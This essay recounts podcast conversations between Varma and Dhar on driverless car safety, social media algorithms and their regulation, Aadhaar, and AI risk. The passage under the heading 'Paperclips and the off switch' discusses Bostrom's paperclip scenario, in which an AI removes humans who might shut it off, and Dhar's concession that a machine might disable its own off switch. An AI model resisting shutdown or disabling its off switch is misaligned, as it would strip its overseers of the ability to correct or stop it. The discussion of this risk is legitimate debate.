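Varma used the idea behind his podcast's name to explain this double standard. If driverless cars cut road deaths to a tenth, people would still object, because they would see the child killed outside a school but not the many people whose lives had been saved. He had met the same objection as a cricket journalist, when critics of the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye complained that it was imperfect. He supported the system because he thought that if umpires were right 93% of the time alone and 97% with Hawk-Eye, cricket should use it.

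His hypothetical no longer looks far-fetched. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Deaths are harder to compare, since there is only about one for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. Varma's argument also leaves out who bears the remaining risk. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with experimental cars, and by Varma's own principles that lack of consent should matter.

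### Platforms and the state

Dhar thought social media showed what happens when people give a machine the wrong goal. A company sets its program to maximise advertising revenue. The program detects that people are more likely to accept a suggested friend when they have other friends in common, and that users with tightly connected friends spend more time on the site and so see more advertisements. It therefore keeps suggesting friends of friends. This creates an echo chamber, which the company can ignore as factories once ignored the rivers they polluted.

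Varma put more of the blame on people. He said they crave approval, and the Facebook "like" button let them win it by taking more extreme positions. He did not think the platforms intended this, and he was glad that YouTube tracked his tastes closely enough to find him good videos. He asked what right anyone had to stop people who chose their echo chambers. Dhar wondered how much choice they had when an algorithm had arranged what they saw.

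Dhar proposed three rules, modelled on the regulation of finance:

1. Platforms should verify who their users are, as banks do, though users could still post under pseudonyms.
2. They should keep records of their recommendations for regulators to inspect.
3. They should let regulators see what their algorithms do and with what results.

Varma liked these rules because he thought they did not give the state too much power. He agreed that the first would improve behaviour but doubted that the other two would change much. Dhar had imagined regulators discovering that an algorithm had increased teenage suicides. Varma asked how anyone could identify the cause among so many influences. An algorithm that introduces like-minded teenagers might drive some to despair and save others, but only the deaths would be visible. He feared that if transparency failed to solve the problem, the state would use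 the failure as a pretext for going further.

Dhar admitted that he had invented the example and said that regulators should do nothing where the data show no harm. His argument was stronger than Varma's, because nobody can answer Varma's question about causes without the records that the second rule would preserve. Varma might have challenged the first rule more. The state can force a platform that knows every user's identity to reveal it, which should worry Varma, who told Dhar that the state is "always and without exception" malign.

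Varma was much less accommodating about Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Dhar thought it had done more good than harm by giving hundreds of millions of people an official identity. Varma objected that the government had imposed it, whatever its benefits. He asked Dhar to imagine a state that could keep everyone in permanent bliss through electrodes in the brain. Varma would refuse the electrodes because he regards individual autonomy as sacred. Dhar didn't accept the scenario's assumptions, such as a state that never makes mistakes. He added that private platforms had in some ways become more powerful than governments.

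### Paperclips and the off switch

Towards the end Varma read out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI would do better without humans, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. Varma asked whether AI was a threat in itself, and not just because it brought out the worst in people.

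Dhar recognized this as a larger version of his advertising example, with a machine pursuing the goal it was given and producing results nobody wanted. He expected people to build in adequate safeguards, but conceded that a machine might disable its own off switch and said he had no answer to that. His optimism therefore rested on confidence in human ingenuity rather than on any particular safeguard.

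In both conversations Varma connected the danger with machines becoming conscious. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on this, since a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Varma also treated artificial general intelligence, or AI with a human range of abilities, as something like human consciousness. Dhar separated the two. He did not know whether machines could be conscious, but thought general intelligence was mostly common sense, which machines could learn from data much as infants do. He had visited a laboratory around 1990 where researchers were trying to write common sense into a program called Cyc, and thought the project misguided. The success of language models since then supports his view, though they learned mainly from text rather than by watching how objects move, as infants do.

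Varma asked Dhar what would stop a machine that surpassed humans from refusing to be their slave, and whether people would have any moral claim over it beyond being flesh and blood. Dhar did not settle either question. They are harder to dismiss if, as Varma believes, the brain is a machine that someone will one day figure out.

Varma raised human extinction with both guests but did not tell either how likely he thought it was. He also took no position with them on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. When he spoke to Dhar about regulation, he discussed social media and government data, not the development of powerful AI. He ended by saying that he was an optimist too, partly because two people could have such a conversation across an ocean.

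### ChatGPT and Dhar's return

In June 2023 Rajagopalan interviewed Varma about podcasting and writing online, and they discussed how to use ChatGPT productively, according to Ideas of India (2023). Mercatus, the research centre behind her podcast, also lists the role of AI among the subjects they discussed.

Dhar, who had just written the book *Thinking With Machines*, returned to Varma's show on 1 December 2025 for almost three and a half hours. In *Ep 432*, Varma (2025) presented the conversation as a history of AI told through Dhar's life. Varma's notes link to the paperclip argument and to Dhar's 2018 talk on when to trust machines, both of which had come up in 2020. New additions include the Damodaran Bot, Dhar's attempt to automate the way the finance professor Aswath Damodaran values companies. The notes also link to an old television interview with Aldous Huxley, whose novel *Brave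 New World* describes a society that keeps its people docile with pleasure.

In 2020 Dhar said that he did not worry enough about dystopias, but that the thought of technology serving the ugly side of human nature kept him up at night. In an interview of 28 December 2025 with The Motley Fool (2026), he said he feared that people were slipping into "a Huxleyan kind of world", perhaps without realising it, and gradually disempowering themselves. This is close to the electrode scenario that Varma had put to him five years earlier, except that no government is forcing anyone. Varma could reject the electrodes because he had not consented to them, but that objection does not apply if people willingly give up control, little by little, for convenience.
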